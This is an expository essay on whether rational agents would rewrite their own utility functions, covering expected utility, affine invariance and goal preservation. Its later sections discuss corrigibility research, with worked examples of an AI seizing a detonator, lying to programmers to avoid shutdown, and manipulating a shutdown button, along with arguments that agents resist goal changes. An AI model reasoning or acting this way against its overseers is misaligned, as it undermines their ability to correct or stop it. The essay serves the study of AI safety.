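# Whether rational agents would modify their own utility functions, such as to become utility monsters

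## What a utility function is and what it is not

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that ranking options by their expected values matches the agent's own ranking. Economists mostly treat the function as fixed, although habit, illness and upbringing change what real people want. A computer program that can rewrite its own code may not fit this assumption at all, so whether a rational agent would ever change its own utility function is a practical question for such a program.

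The standard example is a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) starts with such a machine, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that begins below human level and becomes more intelligent. If it finds the part of its code that makes it care about paperclips, should it edit that code to change what it wants?

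An agent that maximises paperclips might be tempted to edit its utility function in several ways. It could replace paperclips with something easier to make, or install a function that returns an enormous number whatever happens. It could add a million to the value of every outcome, hoping to make bad outcomes good. It could also try to become a utility monster, a being that gets so much more utility from resources than others do that a rule maximising total utility would give it nearly everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick invented the monster as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require that everyone else "be sacrificed in the monster's maw", as quoted in *Destroying the Utility Monster*.

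Whether any of these edits would benefit the agent depends on what "utility" means. In this debate, the word can mean a representation of preferences, a number inside a machine, or how well a life goes. Decision theorists use it in the first sense.

### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

Someone about to go for a long walk can carry an umbrella or leave it at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the case to separate acts (take it, leave it), states of the world outside the walker's control (rain, no rain) and outcomes (wet, dry but encumbered, dry and free). Put the chance of rain at 0.6, and give the outcomes utilities of 0, 5 and 10. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the outcomes' utilities, with each one weighted by its probability if the walker does A:

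EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o

Taking the umbrella yields a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it yields an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the outcomes keep the same order but have utilities of 2, 4 and 8, taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A choice under risk therefore depends on the spacing between the utilities as well as their order, and that spacing needs some basis.

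Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used preferences between gambles to measure how far apart outcomes are in utility. A gamble, or lottery, is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She compares going to Bangkok for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If she were indifferent when the chance was 1/10, Bangkok would have a utility of 0.1, barely better than Amsterdam.

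The numbers are based on which risks the traveller would take, not on how much she says she would enjoy any of these cities. According to the HET Website's history of the theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences over lotteries and deduced the preferences over outcomes from them.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The method works only if the agent's preferences are consistent, and von Neumann and Morgenstern identified four axioms that suffice. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence, as Demski explains in a short summary for the Alignment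 Forum, means that replacing an item in a gamble with a better one, and leaving the rest unchanged, cannot make the gamble worth less.

Transitivity has the most direct defence. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture on self-improving machines, Omohundro (2009) imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person can drive in circles forever, wasting fuel, without ending up anywhere he prefers to where he started. A trader who charged him a small fee on each circuit could eventually take all his savings.

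The other axioms are easier to doubt. An agent might have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach sixty, which would violate completeness. Continuity seems to require a person to accept some tiny risk of death for ten dollars. Many people say they never would, but the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

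The French economist Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample to independence in 1953. One ticket is drawn from a hundred, numbered 1 to 100. In the first choice, option 1 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest, while option 2 pays $2,400 on every ticket. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same, except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. Many of the same people now prefer option 1. This switch violates independence, because both options changed in the same way. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, and others that the axiom is too strong. Either way, no utility function over these cash prizes represents both of their choices as maximising expected utility.

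If an agent meets all four conditions, the theorem guarantees that there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected u. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by an expected utility meets the conditions. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", which the essay *Pinpointing Utility* quotes with approval.

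The theorem shows only that the agent behaves as if it were maximising u. The agent need not contain u, compute it, or feel anything when it is high. The theorem also puts no limit on what the agent cares about. Both a person who gives her dinner money to charity and a machine that turns a galaxy into paperclips can satisfy the axioms.

### One word, three meanings

Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used "utility" in an older sense, to mean pleasure or happiness. This is one account of welfare, which is how well a being's life goes for it. Preference and welfare differ whenever someone cares about anything besides himself. A father who would die to save his child, for example, prefers an outcome in which his own welfare ends. A paperclip machine can have a utility function without having any welfare.

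In a machine, "utility" can also mean a stored number, as distinct from what that number is supposed to track. Omohundro describes a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts the games it has won. A short subroutine could raise the count without the robot playing any chess. That subroutine would be worthless to the robot if its utility function depends on winning games, but it would be the best option if the function depends on the register. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, distinguishes utility functions from the systems that measure utility, and argues that advanced systems would protect both. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* draws a similar distinction between agents that maximise a reward signal and agents whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs".

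A rational agent ranks its options, including changes to its utility function, by the utility function it has now. A machine that maximises paperclips would therefore judge a new function that returns a billion in every circumstance by how many paperclips it expects to result from installing it. The billion would count only if the machine's current function already valued its own output. Much of the argument over self-modification shifts between different meanings of "utility". The most common mistake is to reason that because a rational agent maximises utility, and a function that always returns a billion is very easy to maximise, a rational agent would install that function.

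Others confuse preference with welfare. *Pinpointing Utility* describes a person who would love to be a whale for a day, and sets the scale so that the whale-day has a utility of zero and an ordinary day has a utility of minus 400. An objector says the person must then be experiencing huge disutility every ordinary day. The essay answers that nobody experiences a utility. The number is used to compare outcomes and average over gambles, and the objector has made what programmers call a type error. That seems right for utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, but it would be wrong for pleasure, which people do experience. Any claim that adding a constant turns pain into pleasure must be about pleasure.

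The same confusion underlies the argument that because unhappy people often do well to change their goals, rational agents should be ready to change their utility functions. If an unhappy person values happiness, dropping a hopeless ambition may serve the values she already has. If she values the ambition more than her happiness, the fact that she would be happier without it is not, by her own ranking, enough reason to drop it.

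Adding up utilities across people can lead to the same confusion. Two travellers may have identical preferences over Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, down to the same 0.75. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Cardiff could still delight one of them and be merely the least bad option for the other. An observer cannot tell from their choices among lotteries whose holiday matters more.

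An agent can want to change its utility function because the change would better achieve what the function already values. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that values paperclips and whose programmers will probably switch it off. It calculates that it will end up making more paperclips if it gives the programmers' desires equal weight with paperclips, so it rewrites its utility function. The argument that a function an agent wants to change was never really its utility function confuses wanting different code with wanting different outcomes.

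### Tastes and goals

Much of what people call changing their preferences does not change their utility function. Suppose Ana cares only about how pleasant her dinner is, on a scale from 0 to 10. Broccoli gives her a 2 and pasta a 7. Someone offers her a pill that would make broccoli a 9. The pill would raise her best available dinner from a 7 to a 9, so she takes it, and from then on she orders broccoli instead of pasta.

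The pill changed Ana's palate, which is something her utility function is about, but not the function itself. Before the pill she ranked a dinner of pleasantness 9 above one of pleasantness 7, and she still does. A waiter who kept a record of her orders would wrongly conclude that her preferences had reversed, because "broccoli" is too coarse a description of an outcome for Ana, who distinguishes broccoli that tastes good from broccoli that tastes bad. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who likes lemonade better on hot days has to treat lemonade in the heat and lemonade in the cold as separate outcomes.

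The pill is therefore an ordinary gamble, and Ana can assess it the same way as the umbrella. Suppose it works four times in five and otherwise leaves a metallic taste that lowers pasta to 4. Her expected pleasantness is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8, which is still higher than 7.

A pill that changed her goals would work differently. Suppose it left her sense of taste alone but made her want to eat broccoli for its own sake, whether or not she enjoyed it. She would then eat broccoli every night, although it scores only 2 on the utility function she had before taking the pill, five points less than the dinner she would otherwise choose. She should therefore refuse the pill if she judges it by that original function.

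The same pill can change one person's tastes and another person's goals. Suppose someone offers Ana thirty dollars to eat a cricket, along with a pill that removes her disgust. If she objects only to the taste, the pill removes her objection. If she objects to eating crickets as such, the pill removes her willingness to act on that objection, so she has a reason to refuse. Which case applies depends on how she ranks "cricket, enjoyed" against "no cricket" before she takes the pill. In an old joke, a man is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand it. The joke works because his dislike is a taste, whereas his reasoning would be sound if avoiding spinach were his goal.

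Any change of goals could be described as a change of taste if the agent had a deeper goal that the visible one served. But claiming that a paperclip machine has such a goal, such as succeeding at whatever its code currently tells it to pursue, is a substantive claim about the machine because it implies different behaviour. A machine with that deeper goal would switch to thumbtacks if they were easier to make, whereas a machine that wants paperclips would switch only if doing so led to more paperclips.

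### A function with a location

A utility function is a mathematical abstraction with no physical location, but a machine may store one in a particular part of its memory. Omohundro argues in his lecture that a rational system will nearly always keep its utility function, and that the exceptions all arise because utility functions are "explicitly represented physically in the world".

Not every agent stores its utility function explicitly in memory. A system's first builders may leave its goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. If its choices satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, their theorem guarantees that some utility function describes those choices, but that function does not appear in the code as a line that could be edited. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to write out their goals explicitly, because each version must specify the goals its successors will pursue.

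*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) formalizes the physical point that an agent with sufficiently versatile actuators can usually find some way to damage its own internals or reprogram itself. In the formal model, one part of each action affects the environment and the other sets either the agent's next policy (its rule for picking actions) or its next utility function, depending on the version of the model. The agent can make any modification at any time, which by the paper's own account overestimates what real agents could do.

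Once the function is a physical thing, the agent can have preferences about it, as it can about any other object. Omohundro gives the deliberately perverse example of an agent whose utility is the total future time for which the function stored inside it has the value zero. It does best by overwriting that function with one that is always zero. Storing a function also takes memory. Miller and colleagues consider an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When it proves the conjecture, it has learned a fact and doesn't need to change its goals, but it might still delete the half of the function that no longer applies, to save memory.

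Other agents may also be able to inspect the function. Its observability, or how much they can learn by inspecting it, depends on how the code is written as well as on what the agent wants. In Miller and colleagues' story, the machine comes to suspect that its programmers do not believe it has changed. It rewrites the algorithm that determines its utility function so that humans can follow the algorithm more easily, while a plain-language description of the function stays the same.

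## Why rescaling or shifting a utility function changes nothing

A machine that stores its utility function in memory could double every number in it, or add a million to each one, without changing any of its choices. An agent's preferences determine its utility function only up to a positive affine transformation. This means that if u represents the agent's preferences, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. Doubling is the case where a = 2 and b = 0, and adding a million is the case where a = 1 and b = 1,000,000.

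### The theorem and its proof

Replacing a utility function u with au + b, for any constants a > 0 and b, preserves the preferences over lotteries that u represents, and no other change to u does.

The first claim takes two lines to prove. If v = au + b, and a lottery L yields each outcome o with probability p(o), then, because the probabilities sum to 1,

E_L[v] = Σ p(o) × (a × u(o) + b) = a × E_L[u] + b

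Since a is positive, one lottery has a higher expected v than another exactly when it has a higher expected u.

A traveller assigns a utility of 0 to Amsterdam, 6 to Bangkok and 10 to Cardiff. She can go to Bangkok for certain or toss a fair coin between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The coin toss has an expected utility of 5, so she chooses Bangkok. Doubling each utility and subtracting 200 gives −200, −188 and −180. The coin toss now has an expected utility of −190, so she still chooses Bangkok at −188, even though every number is negative. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 36 and 100, which keeps the cities in the same order. But the coin toss now has an expected utility of 50 and Bangkok only 36, so she would toss the coin. Squaring therefore changes her preferences about risk.

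The second claim needs a little more work. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, proves it by using two outcomes as reference points. Let u and v represent the same preferences, let the agent prefer x to y, and let z be an outcome between them. The agent is indifferent between z and some lottery that yields x with probability λ and y otherwise. Because u represents that indifference,

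λ = (u(z) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y))

Because v represents it too, v(z) = λv(x) + (1 − λ)v(y). Substituting for λ gives v(z) = au(z) + b, where

a = (v(x) − v(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)) and b = v(y) − a × u(y)

Both functions rank x above y, so a is positive. Neither a nor b depends on z, so the same values work for every outcome between y and x. A similar argument covers outcomes better than x or worse than y. In the traveller's case, if Amsterdam's utility changes from 0 to −200 and Cardiff's from 10 to −180, a must be 2 and b must be −200. Bangkok's utility must then be −188 for her preferences to stay the same.

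If a were negative, the agent's preferences would reverse. If a were zero, every outcome would get the same number and the agent would be indifferent to everything. The function that returns a billion whatever happens has a = 0.

Suppose a second agent likes one lottery at least as much as another whenever the first agent does. Denti also shows that the second agent then either has exactly the first agent's preferences or is indifferent among all lotteries. So if an agent rewrites its utility function as anything other than a constant or a positive affine transformation of the old one, it will rank some lottery lower than another when it used to rank it at least as high.

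### What the numbers measure

A positive affine transformation preserves the ratios of differences between utilities. Bangkok is 6/10 of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff under u and 12/20 of the way under 2u − 200. Both fractions equal 0.6, the chance of Cardiff that would make the traveller indifferent between going to Bangkok and gambling between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Squaring the utilities under u lowers this chance to 0.36. A positive affine transformation can change signs, levels and ratios of levels. Cardiff's utility is 1.67 times Bangkok's under u and 0.96 times Bangkok's under 2u − 200.

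A scale with these properties is an interval scale, and the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are the usual examples. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The middle temperature is halfway between the others on both scales, but it is twice the lowest only in Celsius. Penn State's *Interval and Ratio Levels* points out that zero degrees does not mean an absence of temperature on either scale. Zero metres and zero feet, by contrast, are the same length. The psychologist S. S. Stevens wrote in 1946 that the zero of an interval scale is "a matter of convention or convenience", as quoted in Open Measure's *Interval Scale (Dictionary Entry)*.

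Temperature has an absolute zero, but an agent's choices among lotteries don't determine a zero for utility, because the same choices fit any zero. Whether pleasure has a natural zero is a separate question. Arbital's *Utility function* concludes that there is no invariant way of saying how much utility an agent scored over its life, since one could as easily say that it scored twice as much.

### Keener or better off

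Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips considers multiplying its utility function by a million. Afterwards it would rank every plan as it does now, so it would carry out the same plans and make the same number of paperclips. The edit therefore has no value under its current function. If the edit used enough electricity to make one paperclip, the machine should not make it.

The edit would not make the machine want paperclips more either. How much an agent wants something depends on what it would give up to get it, and the edit multiplies the value of that too. The traveller gains 4 units of utility by going to Cardiff instead of Bangkok, so she would pay a fee that lowers her utility by 1 unit but refuse one that lowers it by 5. If she multiplies all her utilities by a million, the gain becomes 4 million and the losses become 1 million and 5 million, so she still pays the first fee and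 refuses the second.

An agent can come to want one thing more only relative to other things. If a machine values paperclips and thumbtacks at 1 each, then multiplies only the value of paperclips by a million, it will melt down 900,000 thumbtacks to make one paperclip. Arbital makes a similar point about risk. If an agent values one gain at a million and another at 1, measured from the same starting point, it should give up the smaller gain for any chance greater than one in a million of getting the larger one. Few people who casually assign such numbers would accept that trade.

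Adding a million to every utility would not make the agent better off by its own standards. An outcome at −50 would move to 999,950, but every alternative would also go up by a million, so the agent would try just as hard to avoid that outcome as before.

Rescaling or shifting a utility function only renumbers outcomes, and it is a mistake to confuse this with replacing them. *Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) illustrates the difference with four outcomes, Death, Coal, Cake and Heaven, spaced along a line. Renumbering them is like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and Death is as bad as ever. Replacing them means that whoever would have got Death now gets Bread, whoever would have got Coal gets Cake, and so on. Someone facing Death would be very glad of the replacement but would have no reason to care about the renumbering.

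The uniqueness theorem covers only renumbering the same outcomes. If someone instead replaces every outcome in two gambles but keeps their order and spacing, expected utility theory implies the better gamble remains better, provided both gambles have an expected utility. Goodsell discusses a gamble that has none. It gives a utility of −2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, −8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Its expected utility would be −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 and so on, which never settles on a value.

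Goodsell proposes extra axioms under which shifting or stretching all the outcomes never changes which of two gambles is better, and flipping the scale always reverses their order. Together with standard axioms, these imply that the gamble is exactly as good as getting −1/2 for certain. A short calculation gives the same answer. Half the time the gamble pays −2, and the other half it is equivalent to the same gamble with every payoff multiplied by −2. If the gamble is worth V, then V = ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−2V), so V = −1/2.

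### A constant added to one branch

Raising only Amsterdam's utility, from 0 to 5, changes the traveller's preferences. The coin toss is then worth 7.5, which beats Bangkok's 6. Bangkok used to be 60% of the way from the worst city to the best and is now 20% of the way.

This change is easy to make by accident. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, an online post, gives vanilla ice cream a utility of 3 and chocolate 8, so a 50% chance of chocolate is worth 4 and beats getting vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to both utilities gives 7 and 12, and half of 12 is 6, so the preference seems to reverse. Commenters point out that the third outcome, getting no ice cream, had a utility of 0 and should have gone up to 4. The gamble is then worth 8 and still beats vanilla.

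Some proposals for controlling AI systems add a constant to one branch on purpose. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a human ready to detonate them if it turns against people. An intelligent AI would first seize the detonator. To remove that motive, Armstrong picks an event X with two possible results, such as a quantum measurement, and lets one result almost certainly trigger the explosives. He then corrects the AI's utility function u in the worlds where that result occurs:

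v(world) = u(world) − U₁ + U₀

Here U₁ is the average utility the AI expects if X triggers the explosives, and U₀ is the average if it does not, given the same history up to that point. If the AI expects 3 paperclips in the first case and 100 in the second, every world in the first case gets an extra 97. The AI then has no reason to try to change the odds that X triggers the explosives. The correction changes how the AI compares the two cases, but not how it ranks worlds within each case, because there it is an ordinary shift.

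In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues study the same idea with a shutdown button. Their agent acts once, sees whether its programmers press the button, and acts again. It follows a normal utility function if they don't press it and a shutdown function if they do. The shutdown function gives a high number for shutting down and a low number for anything else. On its own, the function represents the same preferences whatever the two numbers are, as long as one is higher, but the size of the high number matters once the function is one branch of a larger one.

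Suppose that normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and that the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. The agent can tell a lie that lowers this probability to 0.1 but also lowers the value of normal operation to 9. If shutting down is worth 2, honesty has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and lying has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so the agent lies. If shutting down is worth 30, honesty has an expected utility of 20, but alarming the programmers until the probability is 0.9, with the same loss of value, has 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.9. If shutting down is worth 10, the same as normal operation, the agent does best by being honest.

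To keep the branches level in general, Soares and colleagues add a compensating term to the shutdown branch. It depends on the agent's first action, a₁:

f(a₁) = E[normal utility | no press, a₁] − E[shutdown utility | press, a₁]

After the programmers press the button, f is a fixed number, so it has no effect on the agent's second action and the agent shuts down. Before then, the agent's expected utility is the same whether or not they press it, so the agent has no incentive to make a press more or less likely.

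Soares and colleagues then show that this is not enough. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press would be 10, and the compensating term would raise the utility of shutdown to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm cannot affect the coin.

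The agent also has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its code or builds other machines. Suppose it is writing software for construction equipment and could make the equipment stop when someone presses the shutdown button. It will not do so if this would even slightly reduce its normal utility, however bad the result would be according to the shutdown function, because the compensating term makes up for any loss in the shutdown branch. Armstrong had expected a self-improving AI to carry his correction over into its new utility function unless it had a special reason not to, but he warned that this was not automatic. Soares and colleagues note that a later version of his method avoids the problem with the equipment but makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, which can lead them to take bad gambles.

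The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version in which a system that shuts down receives as much utility as it expects on reaching the state where humans can press the button. The system may still gain by avoiding that state, or by turning itself into a system with no button.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks. It gains a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each one it sells to someone without. A human checks its work at the door 1% of the time, and the robot loses a point if the check finds a mistake. The robot gives everyone a wristband. One remedy is to base the drinks reward on whether the customer would have had a wristband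 if the robot had always checked identification. The robot cannot influence that, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

Giving every outcome in a branch the same utility makes an agent act as if that branch were impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare an agent that is certain a coin will land tails with one whose reward is constant if it lands heads. The second agent will bet on tails at any odds, just as the first will, because losing the bet does not lower its reward. An observer who saw only the bets could not tell whether an agent had a false belief or a constant reward for heads.

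### Machines that respond to the size of the number

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, and a common 32-bit format keeps only about seven significant digits. Near one billion, the numbers it can represent are 64 apart. If a machine adds a billion to utilities of 0, 6 and 10, it will store all three as one billion and become indifferent between the outcomes. Adding a million does less harm, because the gaps there are only 1/16, but it still erases very small differences. Multiplying is usually safer, since the format preserves proportions until the numbers get too large or too small to represent.

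Rounding doesn't contradict the theorem, because the function in memory is no longer u + b. A machine that erased its preferences this way would have damaged itself, judged by its original function. Armstrong noticed a related risk in his scheme. The AI computes the correction by dividing by the probability of a branch, so if it becomes certain that the branch will not occur, it has to divide zero by zero. He preferred a quantum measurement for X partly because its probability should stay fixed.

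Other machines are designed to respond to the size of the numbers. Some programs choose at random but favour options with higher utilities, often by making the probability of each option proportional to e raised to its utility. Offered the sure 6 and the gamble worth 5, such a program takes the sure 6 about 73% of the time. If it multiplies its utilities by ten, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. This raises its average result, measured by its original utilities, from 5.73 to almost 6, so it has a reason to make the edit. The gain comes from choosing the better option more reliably, so an agent that always takes its best option would gain nothing. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change even the random program's behaviour, because the constant cancels out of the probabilities.

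Scale matters much more under a less standard rule, on which an agent averages its present and future utility functions. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who wants AI systems to let people change the systems' goals, borrows this proposal from Richard Pettigrew. His example is a machine that has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1. It can keep its goal and make 500 more, or switch to a goal that values each staple at 10 and make 500 staples. Keeping the goal is worth 1,000 to both its present and future selves. Switching is worth 500 to its present self and 5,000 to its future self, an average of 2,750, so the machine switches.

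If each staple were worth only 1, the average would be 500 and the machine would keep making paperclips. It would break even at 3 per staple. So the size of the numbers does matter for this machine, and Goldstein warns that it could keep its goal, rewrite its function to value each paperclip at 10, and count that as a gain. Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to future utility functions that differ more from the present one. An ordinary expected utility maximiser doesn't need this safeguard, because it never averages in the numbers its future self would assign.

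### One function or a class of functions

Writers disagree somewhat about what "utility function" refers to. Some use it for a single function from outcomes to numbers, in which case an agent has infinitely many, all equally accurate. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) fits this usage, describing the representation of an agent's preferences as "determined up to a positive affine transformation". Others use the term for the whole class of equivalent functions, much as 1/2 and 2/4 are two ways of writing one number. A reply to the ice-cream puzzle would avoid utilities altogether, using only ratios of differences between three outcomes. Chocolate is 8/3 times as far above no ice cream as vanilla is, whatever a and b are.

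A machine that adds a million to the utility of every outcome keeps the same preferences. It has changed its utility function if the term means a single function, but not if it means the whole class of functions that represent those preferences. Both definitions give the same predictions about an ideal agent's behaviour. The first is more convenient for a machine that stores particular numbers in memory, because an engineer may need to describe an edit to those numbers that doesn't affect the machine's goals.

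We can pick a single function from the class by setting two of its values, such as 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. This choice makes no difference to an agent acting on its own preferences, but it can matter a great deal when someone combines the function with another, such as a shutdown function or another person's utility function.

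## Why an agent with fixed goals would usually keep them

Suppose a machine that values only paperclips will make 1,000 of them if it keeps its goal. If it rewrote its utility function to value only staples, it would make 5,000 staples and 100 paperclips. This edit would change what the machine does, unlike adding a million to every utility the function assigns. The machine chooses before the edit takes effect, while it still values only paperclips, so it compares 1,000 paperclips with 100 and keeps its goal.

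According to the argument for goal preservation, an agent keeps its present goals because doing so helps achieve them. The argument depends on several premises, and if one of them fails, the agent may have reason to change its goals.

### The argument, premise by premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, illustrates the argument with Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that he would kill people after taking it, and he doesn't want people to be killed. He would refuse the pill even if it would leave him content with the murders, because his own contentment isn't his goal.

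The first premise is that an agent judges a change of goals by its present goals. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design with this feature, called the Gödel machine. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would raise its expected utility. The proof must use the utility function the machine has before the rewrite, so a high score on an easier new goal can't justify adopting that goal.

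The argument also assumes that the agent's later actions depend on its later goals. A paperclip machine that is about to be melted down loses nothing by wanting staples for its last minute. Wanting paperclips must also lead the agent to make more of them than wanting something else would. This is nearly always true, but if making staples produced 1,001 paperclips as a by-product, the same reasoning would lead the machine to switch.

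The agent must be able to foresee all this. Finally, the change of goal must have no other effects that outweigh the loss.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this conclusion "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent should change its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant. For example, a paperclip machine that buys steel wire should switch to aluminium as soon as it learns that aluminium wire is cheaper and works as well.

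The argument also gives the machine a reason to guard against accidental changes to its goal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a fault in its memory will turn it into a staple machine. The fault would result in 900 fewer paperclips, so the expected loss is 90, and the machine should be willing to give up to 90 paperclips to prevent it.

For some agents, keeping their goals matters more than surviving. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself exactly or move to another body. Destroying a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would do little harm to that goal if an exact copy carried on, but changing the goal to making staples would do it great harm, even if the machine survived. People tend to see survival as more basic, and he suggests this is because survival is usually one of their final goals.

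Omohundro calls goal preservation a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Likewise, the paperclip machine doesn't need to feel attached to its goal to have a reason to keep it, since changing the goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

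If an agent judges possible new goals only by its present ones, greater intelligence need not change its goals, although a common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that making paperclips is silly. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers a paperclip maximiser that starts to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It decides by asking which goal would lead to more paperclips, so it may understand every argument for ecosystems and still find none of them relevant. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) connects this to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce one by itself. Someone who thinks that reason can produce new motives will be less convinced, but they are rejecting the premise that the agent judges new goals only by its present ones.

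Even adding a goal can set back an agent's existing goals. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose owner wants it to value checkers too. The robot would resist, because playing checkers would take time away from chess.

It is less clear how far the argument generalises, because most agents have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to a parallel argument about self-preservation. Surviving might help an agent achieve one goal without helping it achieve its goals as a whole, depending on what the other goals are and how much weight each has. The same is true of keeping a single goal. For example, a machine that values both paperclips and staples might waste hours recalculating the best mix, and do better overall if it stopped caring about one of them. The argument is safer when "goal" means the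 agent's whole utility function, since that already includes the weights.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom predicted. Because this is only a bias, it fits the premises above, some of which hold only usually.

People don't clearly fit this pattern, because they often let their values drift without much concern. Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what their final goals are. Such a person may want her beliefs about her goals to change as she learns more, which is different from wanting the goals themselves to change.

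### Two reasons to edit the function anyway

Omohundro identifies two exceptions that do not depend on how others treat the agent. In one, the agent cares about the form of its own utility function. His example of an agent that wants its stored function to equal zero is artificial, but Bostrom gives a more natural one. An agent might have the final goal of becoming motivated by compassion. If it is not yet motivated that way, changing its motivation would serve its present goal.

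Gandhi could be such an agent if he wanted to be more compassionate than he is. He would refuse the murder pill and accept a compassion pill, judging both by the values he already has. If he wanted compassion for its own sake, he would take the compassion pill even if it didn't change how he treated anyone.

The other exception is the cost of storing the function. Suppose that having some part of the function in memory will raise the agent's utility by g if a certain situation arises, that the situation has probability p, and that storing that part costs c, all measured by the present function. The agent should delete that part if

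c > p × g

Suppose a machine values titanium paperclips as well as steel ones, but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever finding titanium. If it found some and still valued titanium paperclips, it would make 500 that it otherwise wouldn't. Keeping the titanium goal in memory is therefore worth half a paperclip on average. If the machine could use that memory to run its press better and make two more steel paperclips, it should delete the goal. If the chance of finding titanium were 1 in 100, the goal would be worth five paperclips and the machine should keep it. Deleting the goal is risky if the odds could change, because a machine that later found titanium would have no reason to restore the goal.

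In both exceptions, the agent still evaluates the edit with its present utility function. The premise about other effects fails, because the edit does something the agent values besides changing its later choices. The same is true of Omohundro's remaining exception, which concerns how others respond to an agent's goals.

### Realistic and ignorant agents

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter formalized the argument as theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Each action in their model has a world part and a modification part. In the modification part, the agent can choose the function it already has, which leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent receives a percept (whatever it observes), and the next step begins.

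The agent's utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies later utility by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, once for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the agent gets a utility of 1 at every step, the discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

The behaviour of the agent depends on how it predicts its own future. Let h be the history so far, a the action it is considering, e the next percept, u its present utility function and π its present policy. Let π′ be the policy it will follow after the modification in a. Everitt and colleagues define two ways to value the action, an ignorant one and a realistic one:

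Q_ig(h, a) = E[u(h, a, e) + γ × V_ig(π; h, a, e)]

Q_re(h, a) = E[u(h, a, e) + γ × V_re(π′; h, a, e)]

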